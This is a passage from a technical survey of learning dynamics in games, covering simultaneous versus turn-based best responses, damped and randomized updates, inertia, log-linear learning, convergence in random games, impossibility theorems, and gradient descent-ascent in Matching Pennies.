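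With four firms and A − c = 60, each firm produces 12 at the equilibrium and earns 12 per unit. If all four produce 13 instead, each sees the others producing 39 rather than 36, and its best response is 10.5. All four cut to 10.5, which puts total output below the equilibrium level, so all four then raise output to 14.25. Each firm's error, measured from the equilibrium, is 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, and so on.

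If each of n firms produces e more than its equilibrium output, each responds to the others' total excess of (n − 1)e by cutting its own output to (n − 1)e/2 below equilibrium. Each round therefore multiplies the error by −(n − 1)/2. With two firms the error halves in size each round, with three it changes sign without shrinking, and with four or more it grows. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to the economists Palander and Theocharis, who reached it independently. Theocharis published it in 1960.

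The Cournot game is a potential game, and its potential shows why simultaneous best responses start to fail at three firms. Suppose each of n firms changes its output by d to reach its best response. Each firm's move alone would raise the potential by d², but each pair of firms moving together in the same direction also lowers it by d², which is the interaction term I for joint switches from the previous section. There are n gains and n(n − 1)/2 losses, so the losses equal the gains with three firms and exceed them with four or more.

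The errors cannot grow forever, because no firm can produce a negative amount. In the four-firm example, all the firms stop producing in the seventh round. Each then sees an empty market and produces 30, the amount a monopolist would choose. With 120 units on sale the price collapses, and all four stop again. Liu and colleagues prove that when the price is linear, simultaneous best responses always end either at the equilibrium or in a two-round cycle, even if the firms have different costs.

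The proof uses the fact that a firm's best response falls when the others produce more. If every firm produces at least as much in round s as in round t, then every firm produces at most as much in round s+1 as in round t+1, and the original order returns one round later. If two rounds that can be compared in this way are an even number of rounds apart, each firm's output at that interval can only move in one direction from then on. It must converge because it stays between 0 and A. In an example from the paper, four firms with no costs and A = 20 alternate between producing 10 units each and producing nothing. Total output therefore switches between 40 and 0, whereas at the equilibrium it would be 16, with each firm selling 4 units at a price of 4.

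Firms that take turns avoid these problems, however many firms there are. Each revision raises the potential, which has a single peak at the equilibrium. If the four firms start at 13 and revise in order, the first still cuts to 10.5, but the second responds to that cut by reducing only to 11.75. The third then goes to about 12.4 and the fourth to about 12.7. After one more rotation, every firm is within half a unit of 12.

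### Moving part of the way

Firms that update simultaneously can also reach the equilibrium if each moves only a fraction λ of the way from its current output to its best response. An error shared by all n firms is then multiplied by 1 − λ(n + 1)/2 each round. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 4/(n + 1). That limit is 0.8 for four firms and about 0.04 for a hundred.

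Small steps are slow to remove differences between firms. If one firm produces more than another, full best responses halve the difference in each round, because both firms are responding to nearly the same total. With partial steps, the difference only shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ/2. The best choice of λ balances the two kinds of error, which gives λ = 4/(n + 2):

| Firms | λ must be below | Best λ | Share of the error left after each round |
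|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 98% |

Two firms do best with full steps. A hundred firms need about 35 rounds to halve their errors, whereas if they took turns, they would need 100 steps just to revise once each.

To choose a small enough step, firms have to know roughly how many of them there are. A firm that overestimates the number only adjusts too slowly, but if all of them underestimate it badly, the oscillations come back. Liu and colleagues note that even with partial adjustment, firms that fail to reach the equilibrium still end in a two-round cycle, which is their main result.

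### Two servers and a weighted coin

Many choices are all-or-nothing. A program that sends its requests to one of two servers cannot move a sixth of the way to the other, but a group of such programs can, on average, if each switches with probability 1/6.

Suppose that 100 programs share two servers, with 60 on the first and 40 on the second, and that each prefers the server with fewer users. Each of the 60 calculates that if it switched, it would share a server with 40 others instead of 59. If all 60 switch at once, all 100 programs end up on the second server, which is the worst possible imbalance. In the next round all 100 switch back, and the cycle repeats forever.

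If each of the 60 users instead moves with probability 1/6, ten move on average, which leaves 50 on each server. The number of movers has a standard deviation of √(60 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 2.9, so each server usually ends up with about 47 to 53 users.

Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, analyse this rule for users who choose between communication links. If the busier of two links has L users and d more than the other, each of its users moves with probability d/(2L), and nobody on the quieter link moves. The new gap comes only from chance and is typically at most about √(2d), so each round reduces the gap to roughly its square root. If a million users all start on one link, the gap is typically about 1,000 after one round, 45 after two and 10 after three. Moving one at a time, they would need half a million moves to balance the links.

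Even-Dar and Mansour prove that, with n users, the expected number of rounds until no user can gain by moving grows only as log log n for two links, and as log log n + log m for m identical links. This speed depends on users placing equal amounts of traffic on the links. When the amounts differ, there are cases with just two links in which the rules Even-Dar and Mansour study need a number of rounds proportional to √n.

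### Whether selfish agents would hold back

A designer can program agents to move with probability 1/6, but a self-interested agent needs a reason to do so. Even-Dar and Mansour consider this objection with 400 users on one link and 200 on the other. Their rule tells each of the 400 to move with probability 1/4. A user who expects the other 399 to follow the rule should expect an average of 299.25 others on its current link in the next round and 299.75 on the other, so its best response is to stay.

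If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would move. Even-Dar and Mansour solve this by lowering the probability slightly, from d/(2L) to (d − 1)/(2L − 2), which is just under 1/4 here. A user then expects 299.5 others on either link, so has no reason to deviate.

So holding back can be in an agent's own interest if the agent responds to what the others are about to do instead of what they are doing now. Ordinary best response assumes that nobody else will move, which is wrong in a simultaneous update when many agents see the same opportunity.

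### How damped moves compare with taking turns

The users in Even-Dar and Mansour's model need to know the load on every link. In *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, by Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, each task needs to know only the load on its own resource and on one picked at random from all the resources. If its own resource has load X and the one it picked has a smaller load Y, the task moves with probability 1 − Y/X. On the two servers, each of the 60 programs picks the other server with probability 1/2 and then moves with probability 1 − 40/60, or 1/3. The chance of moving is again 1/6, although no program knows the total number of programs.

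The coin toss is essential because, without it, tasks would always move to a better resource when they found one. With two servers, half of the tasks on the busier one would then leave in every round, and each server's load would end up alternating between two thirds and one third of the total.

Berenbrink and colleagues show that when there are far more tasks than resources, the loads become nearly equal in a number of rounds that grows as log log m, where m is now the number of tasks. For perfect balance, their upper bound adds a term of order n⁴ for n resources. This bound holds only if tasks never move to a resource that has just one task fewer. Such a move doesn't benefit the task, and if the rule allows it, the expected time to perfect balance can grow exponentially with the number of resources. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* (2011) extends the approach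 to machines of different speeds on a network, where a task can look only at neighbouring machines.

In a congestion game, agents choose routes or other combinations of shared resources, and each resource gets slower as more agents use it. *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) studies agents that copy one another. In every round, each agent looks at the route of another agent picked at random. If that route would be clearly faster, the agent switches to it with a probability proportional to the relative saving.

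Ackermann and colleagues found that this is not cautious enough when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the delay on a route grows with the d-th power of the number of users, the agents overshoot the balance by a factor of about d. The researchers therefore divide the probability of switching by d. The potential then falls in expectation in every round (in congestion games, lower potential is better). The time until nearly all agents have close to the average delay grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

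Ackermann and colleagues also construct games in which agents who imitate one at a time need exponentially many steps to reach an exactly stable state, even in the most favourable order. The logarithmic result is only about coming close to a stable state, so the comparison favours simultaneous updating less than it seems to. Agents who all update at once can also take very long to reach exact stability. Because agents who only imitate can never discover a route that nobody is using, Ackermann and colleagues suggest that they occasionally try routes at random.

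When there are many similar agents and an approximate balance is good enough, updating simultaneously with damped moves can be much faster than taking turns. The drawback, as Even-Dar and Mansour point out, is that a round of simultaneous moves can make the system worse, whereas the system improves with every step when users move one at a time.

### Waiting at random

Damping works when many agents respond to the same gap, because chance variations in a large group are proportionally small. Random delay also helps when only two agents are stuck in a cycle. With this kind of delay, called inertia, an agent that has found a better action still keeps its current one with some fixed probability.

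In the two-cycle of the previous section, two agents who prefer to match keep switching at the same time and so never match. Suppose instead that each stays put with probability s in any round, independently of the other. If both switch or both stay, they remain mismatched. If exactly one switches, they match and stop. This happens with probability 2s(1 − s) per round, which peaks at one half when s = 0.5, so the agents then match after two rounds on average. Even with s = 0.1, they match after five or six rounds on average.

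Inertia does not make the agents more likely to reach the better equilibrium. In the game where matching on A has a payoff of 2 and matching on B has a payoff of 1, the two agents are equally likely to be the one that switches, so they end up at each equilibrium half of the time.

If each of n agents revises with probability δ, exactly one of them revises with probability nδ(1 − δ)^(n − 1). *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) uses the same formula. Setting δ = 1/n maximises this probability, which then falls only slightly as the group grows, from the 39 per cent already given for ten agents to about 37 per cent for very large groups. When only one agent revises, it is equally likely to be any of them, as under a scheduler that picks one agent at random. Agents without a scheduler therefore wait two to three rounds on average for each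 solo revision, however many of them there are.

This requires the agents to know n roughly. Underestimating n is worse than overestimating it, so an agent that is unsure should guess high. In a large group, if the agents' estimate is ten times the true number, exactly one agent revises in 9 per cent of rounds. If it is a tenth of the true number, about ten agents revise in a typical round, and exactly one revises in only about one round in 2,200.

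Random delay makes agents wait a few rounds, and in some rounds two or more agents still revise together. These collisions can undo what the solo revisions achieved. Agents can make collisions rarer by revising less often. Reducing δ from 1/n to a tenth of that raises the number of solo revisions per collision from 1.4 to about 19, but solo revisions then come four times less often.

### The games in which random delay is enough

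Random delay leads to an equilibrium in many games that have no potential. Weak acyclicity is enough, meaning that from every starting point, some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) contrasts these games with acyclic ones, such as potential games, in which every such sequence leads to an equilibrium.

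Suppose two agents cycle through four joint actions because one is rewarded for matching the other's action and the other for differing. A third agent could end the cycle by switching its own action, but it gains from switching at only one of the four joint actions. If the agents revise in a fixed rotation, the third agent's turn may never come at that joint action, in which case the cycle never ends. A different order would end it within a few steps.

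*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) relies on Peyton Young's 2004 theorem that agents who best-respond with inertia reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. In such a game, a finite sequence of solo best responses leads from any joint action to a pure equilibrium. In each round there is some chance that the right agent moves while all the others stay put, so there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that the agents follow the whole sequence. Because they can keep trying indefinitely, the probability that they always fail is zero. Once they reach an equilibrium without ties, they stay there.

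Milchtaich proves that a scheduler that forbids certain moves can guarantee an equilibrium only if the game is weakly acyclic. Agents with inertia have no such scheduler, but by chance they eventually revise in an order that one would allow.

Agents in this scheme don't need to see when the others revise their choices. In *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (2009), Marden, Young and colleagues go further by designing rules for agents who all choose at once and learn from the payoffs they receive.

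*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) points out that a game that is not weakly acyclic has at least one starting point from which agents who revise one at a time will never settle, whatever the order. Johnston and colleagues find that such games are rare among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, many players and comparatively few actions per player. Their share shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, but acyclic games, including potential games, also become vanishingly rare.

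This is encouraging for agents without a scheduler, but the count treats all rankings of outcomes as equally likely, and the games that people and programs play are not random draws. Johnston and colleagues also leave open how long convergence takes. Young's argument requires only a positive chance of success, and that chance could be too small to matter in practice if there are many agents and the sequence to the equilibrium is long.

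### Why random delay may not pick the best equilibrium

Inertia gets agents to an equilibrium, but they need to make mistakes to get out of a poor one. Log-linear learning has mistakes built in. A revising agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the payoff the action would give against the others' current actions. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. If β is large, the agent nearly always picks the best response, and mistakes that lower its payoff a lot are much rarer than those that lower it a little.

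When one randomly chosen agent revises at a time in a potential game, the long-run share of time spent at each joint action is proportional to e^(βΦ), where Φ is the potential there. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, trace this result to Lawrence Blume's 1993 work. If two joint actions differ only in one agent's choice, that agent's odds of picking one over the other depend on the difference in its payoff, which equals the difference in potential. When the shares of time are proportional to e^(βΦ), the agents therefore move between the two joint actions equally often in each direction, so the shares do not change.

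In the game with payoffs of 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, agents with β = 3 spend 95 per cent of the time at A and 5 per cent at B. As β grows, they spend nearly all their time wherever the potential is highest. Under plain best response, by contrast, agents who reach B stay there.

The result describes the long run, which can be very long. Maddux and colleagues give the first bound on the waiting time that covers all potential games, and it grows exponentially with the number of players. They argue that this is unavoidable in general, because finding the highest potential is computationally hard. So even with a perfect scheduler, a large group may not reach the best equilibrium in a reasonable time.

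The guarantee also depends on agents revising one at a time, and it can fail when they decide independently whether to revise. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer developed a method for finding the long-run states under any schedule, which Penna (2015) summarises in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*. For every change of joint action, the method counts the payoff that the revising agents forgo, measured against what the others were doing before the change. The long-run states are the ones that can be reached from all other states with the least total forgone payoff.

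Under this accounting, a joint best response involves no mistakes, however bad its outcome. Reducing the rate of mistakes therefore does not prevent overcorrection, such as when all agents move at once to the same empty server.

Penna shows how much damage this can do when jobs choose among machines and each wants a lightly loaded one. With 99 equal jobs and five machines, the best split has 20 jobs on each of four machines and 19 on the fifth. A job that moved from a machine with 20 to the fifth would still be one of 20, so moving is as good as staying, and all 20 jobs on a machine may move at once. The machine they leave empty is then the best response for every job, so all 99 may move there. Every other machine is now empty and equally attractive, so the jobs can scatter in any way. They can therefore get from any allocation to any other without a single mistake, and every allocation remains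 possible in the long run, including the one with all 99 jobs on one machine.

Penna compares the busiest machine with what it would be under the best allocation. In the worst case, with five machines:

| How the jobs behave | Busiest machine, as a multiple of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Log-linear learning, one job revising at a time | at most 1.5 |
| Any Nash equilibrium | about 1.67 |
| Log-linear learning, jobs revising independently | 5 |

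The figure of 5 overstates the practical danger. It means that the jobs still spend some share of their time in the terrible allocation as mistakes become rare, but that share could be tiny, because many jobs have to revise together to get there. Penna has a more worrying example, with jobs of different sizes, in which the share of time spent in the best allocation falls to zero. The jobs leave it too easily by moving together, and they settle at allocations whose busiest machine has up to 1.67 times the load of the busiest machine in the best allocation (with five machines; the multiple approaches 2 as machines are added). In this example, independent revision removes the property that made log-linear learning attractive.

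This does not happen in every game. In the matching game above with β = 3, agents who both revise in every round still match on A in about 90 per cent of rounds, compared with 95 per cent when they take turns. Penna finds something similar for agents who share the cost of a link between two points, and so benefit from choosing the same one. If one link is cheapest, they choose it in the long run even when they revise independently, although an ordinary equilibrium could cost up to n times as much. The result does not carry over to agents who start from different places.

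Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, show how to modify the rule for agents who may revise together. In one variant, each agent revises independently, with a probability that falls along with the rate of mistakes. If it falls fast enough, simultaneous revisions become rarer than mistakes, and in the long run the agents again mostly play the joint actions with the highest potential. However, the agents revise less often. If ten agents use β = 3 and each revises with probability e^(−6), at least one revises about once in 40 rounds. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* combines group revision with another relaxation of the original rule, in which a revising agent compares its current action with just one alternative.

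Like assumptions about timing, the assumption that agents can see each other's actions is fragile. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, keep agents updating one at a time but suppose that one agent can no longer see what one other agent is doing. This alone can make long-run outcomes arbitrarily bad, even if the hidden agent hardly affects the other's payoff.

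Researchers still use the original schedule, in which one randomly selected agent revises at each step. Examples are *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) and *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026). This assumption is reasonable when agents' revisions seldom overlap. When they do overlap, the selection of the best equilibrium is the part of the result most likely to fail, and a designer who needs it has to make the agents wait.

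## How the order of turns matters in games in general, and what no order can guarantee

In a potential game, agents who best-respond in turn always settle, whatever the order. Most games have no potential, and in those games agents can go on for ever without settling even if they take turns. Whether they settle often depends on the order of turns.

### A loop that a fixed rotation never leaves

A best-response graph shows how the order of turns matters. It has a node for every joint action. For each agent that could do better by changing its action, an arrow leads from the node to the joint action that results if that agent alone switches to its best response. A node without outgoing arrows is a pure equilibrium. Agents who take turns follow the arrows, and where several arrows leave a node, the schedule determines which one they follow.

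Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three agents who have two actions each. Of the eight joint actions, only (1, 2, 1) is a pure equilibrium. The agents start at (1, 1, 1). While agent 2 plays action 1, agent 1 wants to differ from agent 3, and agent 3 wants to match agent 1. If they revise in the order 1, 2, 3, this happens:

| Turn | Agent | What it does | Joint action afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
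| 1 | 1 | Switches, to differ from agent 3 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | Stays | (2, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | Switches, to match agent 1 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | Switches, to differ from agent 3 | (1, 1, 2) |
| 5 | 2 | Stays | (1, 1, 2) |
| 6 | 3 | Switches, to match agent 1 | (1, 1, 1) |

After six turns the agents are back where they started and it is agent 1's turn to revise again, so they cycle through these four joint actions forever. Agent 2 could end the loop by switching at (1, 1, 1), which leads straight to the equilibrium, but its turn always comes at (2, 1, 1) or (1, 1, 2), where it does better by not switching.

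Suppose that (1, 1, 1) is the only point on the loop where agent 2 wants to switch. The order 1, 3, 2 then gives agent 2 its turn there on the sixth turn, and the agents settle. Drawing the next agent at random also works. At (1, 1, 1), agents 1 and 2 both want to switch and are equally likely to be drawn first, so the agents leave the loop with probability one half on each pass. Leaving takes 12 draws on average.

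### How often a rotation fails

To find out how common such loops are, Heinrich and colleagues drew every payoff independently at random, which makes all best-response graphs without ties equally likely. In such a game with n agents and m actions each, a joint action is an equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ, because each agent has a 1/m chance of playing its best response. There are mⁿ joint actions, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. About 37 per cent of large games have none, a limit that Rinott and Scarsini established in 2000, so no order of turns can take best-responding agents to a pure equilibrium in more than about 63 per cent of large games.

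A fixed rotation does far worse. Let q be the number of combinations of the others' actions that an agent can face, which is mⁿ⁻¹ if everyone has m actions. (If the numbers of actions differ, q is the smallest such count.) For three or more agents, Heinrich and colleagues prove that the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium lies between

1/(4√(nq)) and 6n√(log q)/√q,

so it falls roughly as one over the square root of q.

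The proof depends on the first time an agent faces a combination it has already faced. The agent responds as it did before, and the same agent goes next, so everything from then on repeats. A repeat is likely after about √q laps of the rotation, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday. Until then, each turn has at most about a 1/q chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the chance of reaching one before the repeat is at most about 1/√q. If the turns are random, a repeated combination does not force play to repeat, because a different agent may go next.

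The upper bound is loose. With three agents, it exceeds 100 per cent until each has about 50 actions. The simulations are more informative for small games, and they show that games with the same q have similar chances whatever the number of agents. The exact formula for two agents can therefore serve as an estimate for larger groups:

| Agents | Actions each | q | Rotation reaches a pure equilibrium | Random turns reach one |
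|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | about 17% | about 63% |
| 10 | 2 | 512 | about 8% | about 63% |

With two agents, the order of turns does not affect the chance of success. An agent that gets two turns in a row has nothing to change on the second, so random turns visit the same joint actions as a rotation, but take twice as long on average. For large m, the chance of success is about √(π/m) under both orders.

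### Loops between two agents

Two agents with independent payoffs usually end up in a loop instead of an equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues found that, when each agent has n actions, the number of loops in which each agent cycles through ℓ actions is approximately Poisson with mean 1/ℓ, for any fixed ℓ. An equilibrium counts as a loop with ℓ = 1, so a game has one equilibrium on average. The average total number of loops is about half the natural logarithm of n, which comes to three or four with 1,000 actions each, and the longest loop has a length of order √n.

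These results depend on how the agents' payoffs are related. If the payoffs are identical, every loop is an equilibrium, as in the potential games discussed earlier. If one agent's gain is the other's loss, longer loops are as common as with independent payoffs, but pure equilibria are rare. With five actions each, only about 4 per cent of such games have one.

### Why random turns succeed with three or more agents

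The figure of 63 per cent for random turns was at first supported partly by proof and partly by simulation. Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Zhong proved in 2021 that when each agent has two actions and the number of agents grows, random turns reach a pure equilibrium in almost every game that has one. For more than two actions, Heinrich and colleagues had only simulations, with 10,000 games for each combination of numbers of agents and actions, and they conjectured that the pattern holds generally.

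Two later papers supply most of the missing proof. Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every joint action that is not a pure equilibrium has a path of arrows to every pure equilibrium. In a connected game, play with random turns is certain to settle eventually, because the next few draws always have some chance of following a path to an equilibrium. When there are many agents with comparatively few actions each, all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium are connected.

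*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* covers the opposite case, in which the number of agents is fixed and the number of actions grows. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected approaches 100 per cent for two agents, about 1.3 per cent for three and 0.002 per cent for four.

Counting backwards from an equilibrium explains the difference between two and three agents. Suppose each of n agents has k actions, with k large. Any agent can step into the equilibrium from k − 1 other joint actions. In each of these, each of the other n − 1 agents is already playing a best response with probability 1/k, and an agent that is can step into that joint action from another k − 1. Each group of k − 1 joint actions therefore has, on average, about n − 1 further groups leading to it.

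With two agents, each member of a family has one child on average, so the family is certain to die out and few starting points lead to the equilibrium. With three agents, each member has two children on average, and the family behind any one group dies out with a probability of 20 per cent. Most starting points fail to lead to an equilibrium only if all three of its families die out, which has a probability of 0.2³, or about 0.8 per cent.

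Even the 1.3 per cent overstates the risk to agents who only want to settle at some equilibrium, because a single isolated equilibrium can stop a game from being connected although another can be reached from everywhere. The paper's formulas imply that only about 0.5 per cent of three-agent games with a pure equilibrium have none that can be reached from everywhere.

The proof also uses long loops between two agents, found by holding all the others still. Such a loop would trap the two agents if they were alone. But a third agent that gets a turn at different points of the loop faces a new combination each time, and wanting to switch at just one of them is enough to break the loop.

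A drawback of connectedness, which Johnston and colleagues point out, is that whoever chooses the order of turns in a connected game can steer best-responding agents from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to whichever pure equilibrium that person prefers. When turns are random, the choice of equilibrium is left to chance.

### Speed against success

Random turns can take longer to reach an equilibrium than a fixed rotation. Heinrich and colleagues also tested repeating lists of turns in which every agent appears at least once and the remaining places go to agents drawn at random. With no extra places, such a list is a fixed rotation, and the longer it gets, the more it resembles fully random turns. In three-agent games, longer lists reached an equilibrium more often, but when they did, they took more steps on average. Durand and Gaujal found that a rotation is the fastest order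 on average in potential games, where every order succeeds.

Even when convergence is guaranteed, it may take unreasonably long. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study games in which neighbours benefit from one another's efforts, as when people heating their own flats also warm the flats next door. Each agent's best response is an effort of 1 minus δ times its neighbours' total effort, or zero if that is negative. These games behave like potential games, so the agents approach an equilibrium.

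How fast they do so depends on δ and on the network. For four agents in a ring, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of roughly e^−(1−2δ) with each round of four turns. At δ = 0.4, it halves in three or four rounds. At δ = 0.49, halving it takes about 35 rounds, and the number grows without limit as δ approaches 0.5. In other networks, Misiak and Dziubiński find a different cause of delay: an agent that has been making no effort starts to make one when the others have almost settled, and they all have to adjust again.

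### Rules that use only an agent's own payoffs

The remaining 37 per cent of games have no pure equilibrium for best-responding agents to settle at. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may choose their actions at random. In this mixed equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own probabilities. A rule other than best response might lead agents to it.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a very broad class leads agents to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The agents adjust their probabilities continuously and without randomness, based on everyone's current probabilities but not on the past. Each agent's rule is uncoupled, meaning that it does not depend on the other agents' payoffs. The result holds even if the agents are not rational or do not try to improve. The theorem does not cover some borderline rules, because it requires small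 deviations from the equilibrium to die out at a steady rate.

One version of the proof uses Jordan's game, in which three agents in a circle each want to differ from the next. At the only equilibrium, each agent picks either option with probability 0.5. Suppose agent 1 instead picks one option with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5. If agent 3's payoffs were slightly different, this would be the equilibrium, and a successful rule would have to leave all three agents' probabilities unchanged. Agent 1 cannot tell the two games apart, because only agent 3's payoffs differ, so it must also stay at 0.51 in the original game.

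The same reasoning applies to each agent, so none of them corrects its own deviation while the others are in place. Whether small deviations grow or shrink depends on three growth rates. By a standard result in linear algebra, these add up to the sum of the three agents' rates of self-correction, which is zero. Deviations would die out only if all three growth rates were negative, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

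Hart and Mas-Colell note that a small neighbourhood of such a game is enough for the result, so excluding a few unusual payoffs does not avoid it. The result also does not depend on agents being short-sighted.

### Adding chance, and then memory

Agents that try joint actions at random cannot simply stop when they reach an equilibrium, because no agent can recognise one alone. Each knows only whether it is content itself. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) consider agents who revise in rounds, may choose at random, know their own payoffs but not each other's, and remember only the last round. They prove that no rule for such agents reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

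A content agent has to stay put, because the others might be content too and the current joint action might be the only equilibrium. In the paper's three-agent game, each agent can play A, B or C. When nobody plays C, each wants to differ from the agent before it in the circle. The only pure equilibrium is for all three to play C. If they start at (A, B, A), agents 2 and 3 are content, so only agent 1 may move. Whatever it does, exactly one agent is discontented afterwards, so again only one may move. At most one agent plays C at any time, so they never reach the equilibrium.

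These agents are allowed to update all at once, but they have too little information for more than one to move at a time. The argument does not depend on which agents are allowed to revise, so a scheduler could not help them and could only delay the one agent able to move.

Remembering one more round solves the problem. In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, each agent repeats its action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and it is content with its own payoff, and otherwise chooses at random. All the agents are content only at an equilibrium, so once they repeat one, they stay there for good.

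The rule is slow because the agents have to hit the equilibrium by chance and then repeat it by chance. With ten agents, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, the hit and the repeat each have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the agents need about a million rounds. They also need common rounds, or they would not agree on what counts as a repeat.

For mixed equilibria, a longer but still limited memory of recent rounds is enough to bring the long-run frequencies of actions close to an equilibrium. To also bring the probabilities that agents use in each round close to an equilibrium, they need a more flexible memory that can store something other than the most recent rounds.

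Games that cannot be solved with one round of memory are unusual. Johnston and colleagues credit Hart and Mas-Colell, together with a 2014 paper by Jaggard, Lutz, Schapira and Wright, with showing that they exist at almost every size from three agents upwards. But such a game must contain a loop on which only one agent is discontented at a time. In a large random game, many agents are usually discontented at once, so these games are exponentially rare. Best response with inertia, which uses one round of memory and some randomness, therefore succeeds in nearly all many-agent games that have a pure equilibrium.

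### When nobody controls the timing

Jaggard, Schapira and Wright's result on uncontrolled timing, described earlier, concerns deterministic agents who ignore their own past actions and respond to a limited memory of the others' actions. Some fair schedule can keep such agents from ever settling, even in a potential game. Because the obstacle is the timing, a longer but still limited memory of the others' actions does not help.

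Inertia removes this obstacle in a finite potential game without ties. It breaks two of the premises, because an agent that sometimes keeps its current action is using both chance and its own past. A fair schedule must keep including agents that want to switch, even if an adversary who cannot foresee the agents' coin tosses picks who may revise at each step. As in the earlier argument for inertia, the agents will eventually happen to switch one at a time for long enough to reach an equilibrium, though the adversary can delay this.

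### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that agents would not always succeed even if they shared their payoffs or a central controller moved them all. The theorem covers any deterministic rule without memory that is continuous, meaning that a small change in the agents' current strategies leads to only a small change in the next ones. The rule may use all payoffs, and time may run continuously or in steps. If each agent's own update is continuous, a full lap of a fixed rotation is a single step of this kind, so the theorem applies to rotations too. It does not cover exact best response, which jumps from one action to another.

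The proof uses a game by Kohlberg and Mertens with two players and three actions each. The space of strategies has no holes, but the game's equilibria form a closed loop within it. A rule that led every starting point to the equilibria would shrink the whole space onto that loop, which is as impossible as shrinking a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere. The Conley index, a topological tool that records the holes in a shape, makes this argument precise.

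Games with a whole loop of equilibria are rare coincidences, and Milionis and colleagues show that a rule that works always exists for games without such coincidences. The rule picks one equilibrium in advance and moves all the agents straight towards it, slowing down as they have less to gain by deviating, so they also stop if they meet another equilibrium on the way. The agents are coordinated by this choice of equilibrium, which has to be computed first, and that is believed to take an impractically long time in large games.

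Milionis and colleagues also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. The extension holds for a range of games around the original one, with permitted gains of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. However, it excludes only rules whose possible resting and cycling points are exactly the set of all approximate equilibria. Almost all of the games in that range have no loop of exact equilibria, so in them the straight-line rule ends at an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one.

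## Agents with opposed interests: alternating and simultaneous updates compared

In a zero-sum game, whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The argument that turn-taking converges in potential games generally does not apply here, because a zero-sum game has a potential only if neither agent's choice affects what the other can gain by switching. In Matching Pennies, the textbook example, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. At every joint action one of them wants to switch, so best-responding agents never settle, whether they update in turn or at once. In the only equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability one half.

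The impossibility results of the previous section concern rules that must work in every game, so a rule could still work in this one. Agents can look for a mixed equilibrium by adjusting their probabilities in small steps, and the update schedule determines whether they drift away from it, circle it or reach it.

### Gradient steps in the simplest contest

Let x be one agent's probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails, and let y be the same difference for the other agent, which wants the pennies to match. The y agent then wins xy pennies per round on average, so it tries to raise xy while the x agent tries to lower it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. To keep the algebra simple, let x and y take any value, not just values between −1 and 1.

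In gradient descent-ascent, each agent moves its own number in the direction that helps it, by a step proportional to how much a small change would help. With step size η, simultaneous updating gives

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding these cancels the cross terms and gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore takes the agents further from the equilibrium. At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step, so the distance itself grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

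The agents' combined move is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to their current position. A straight step along the edge of a circle ends outside the circle, so the agents spiral outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and leaves the agents 37 per cent further from the equilibrium. At η = 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and leaves them 3 per cent further out.

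If the agents alternate, the y agent responds to the x agent's new value:

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx′.

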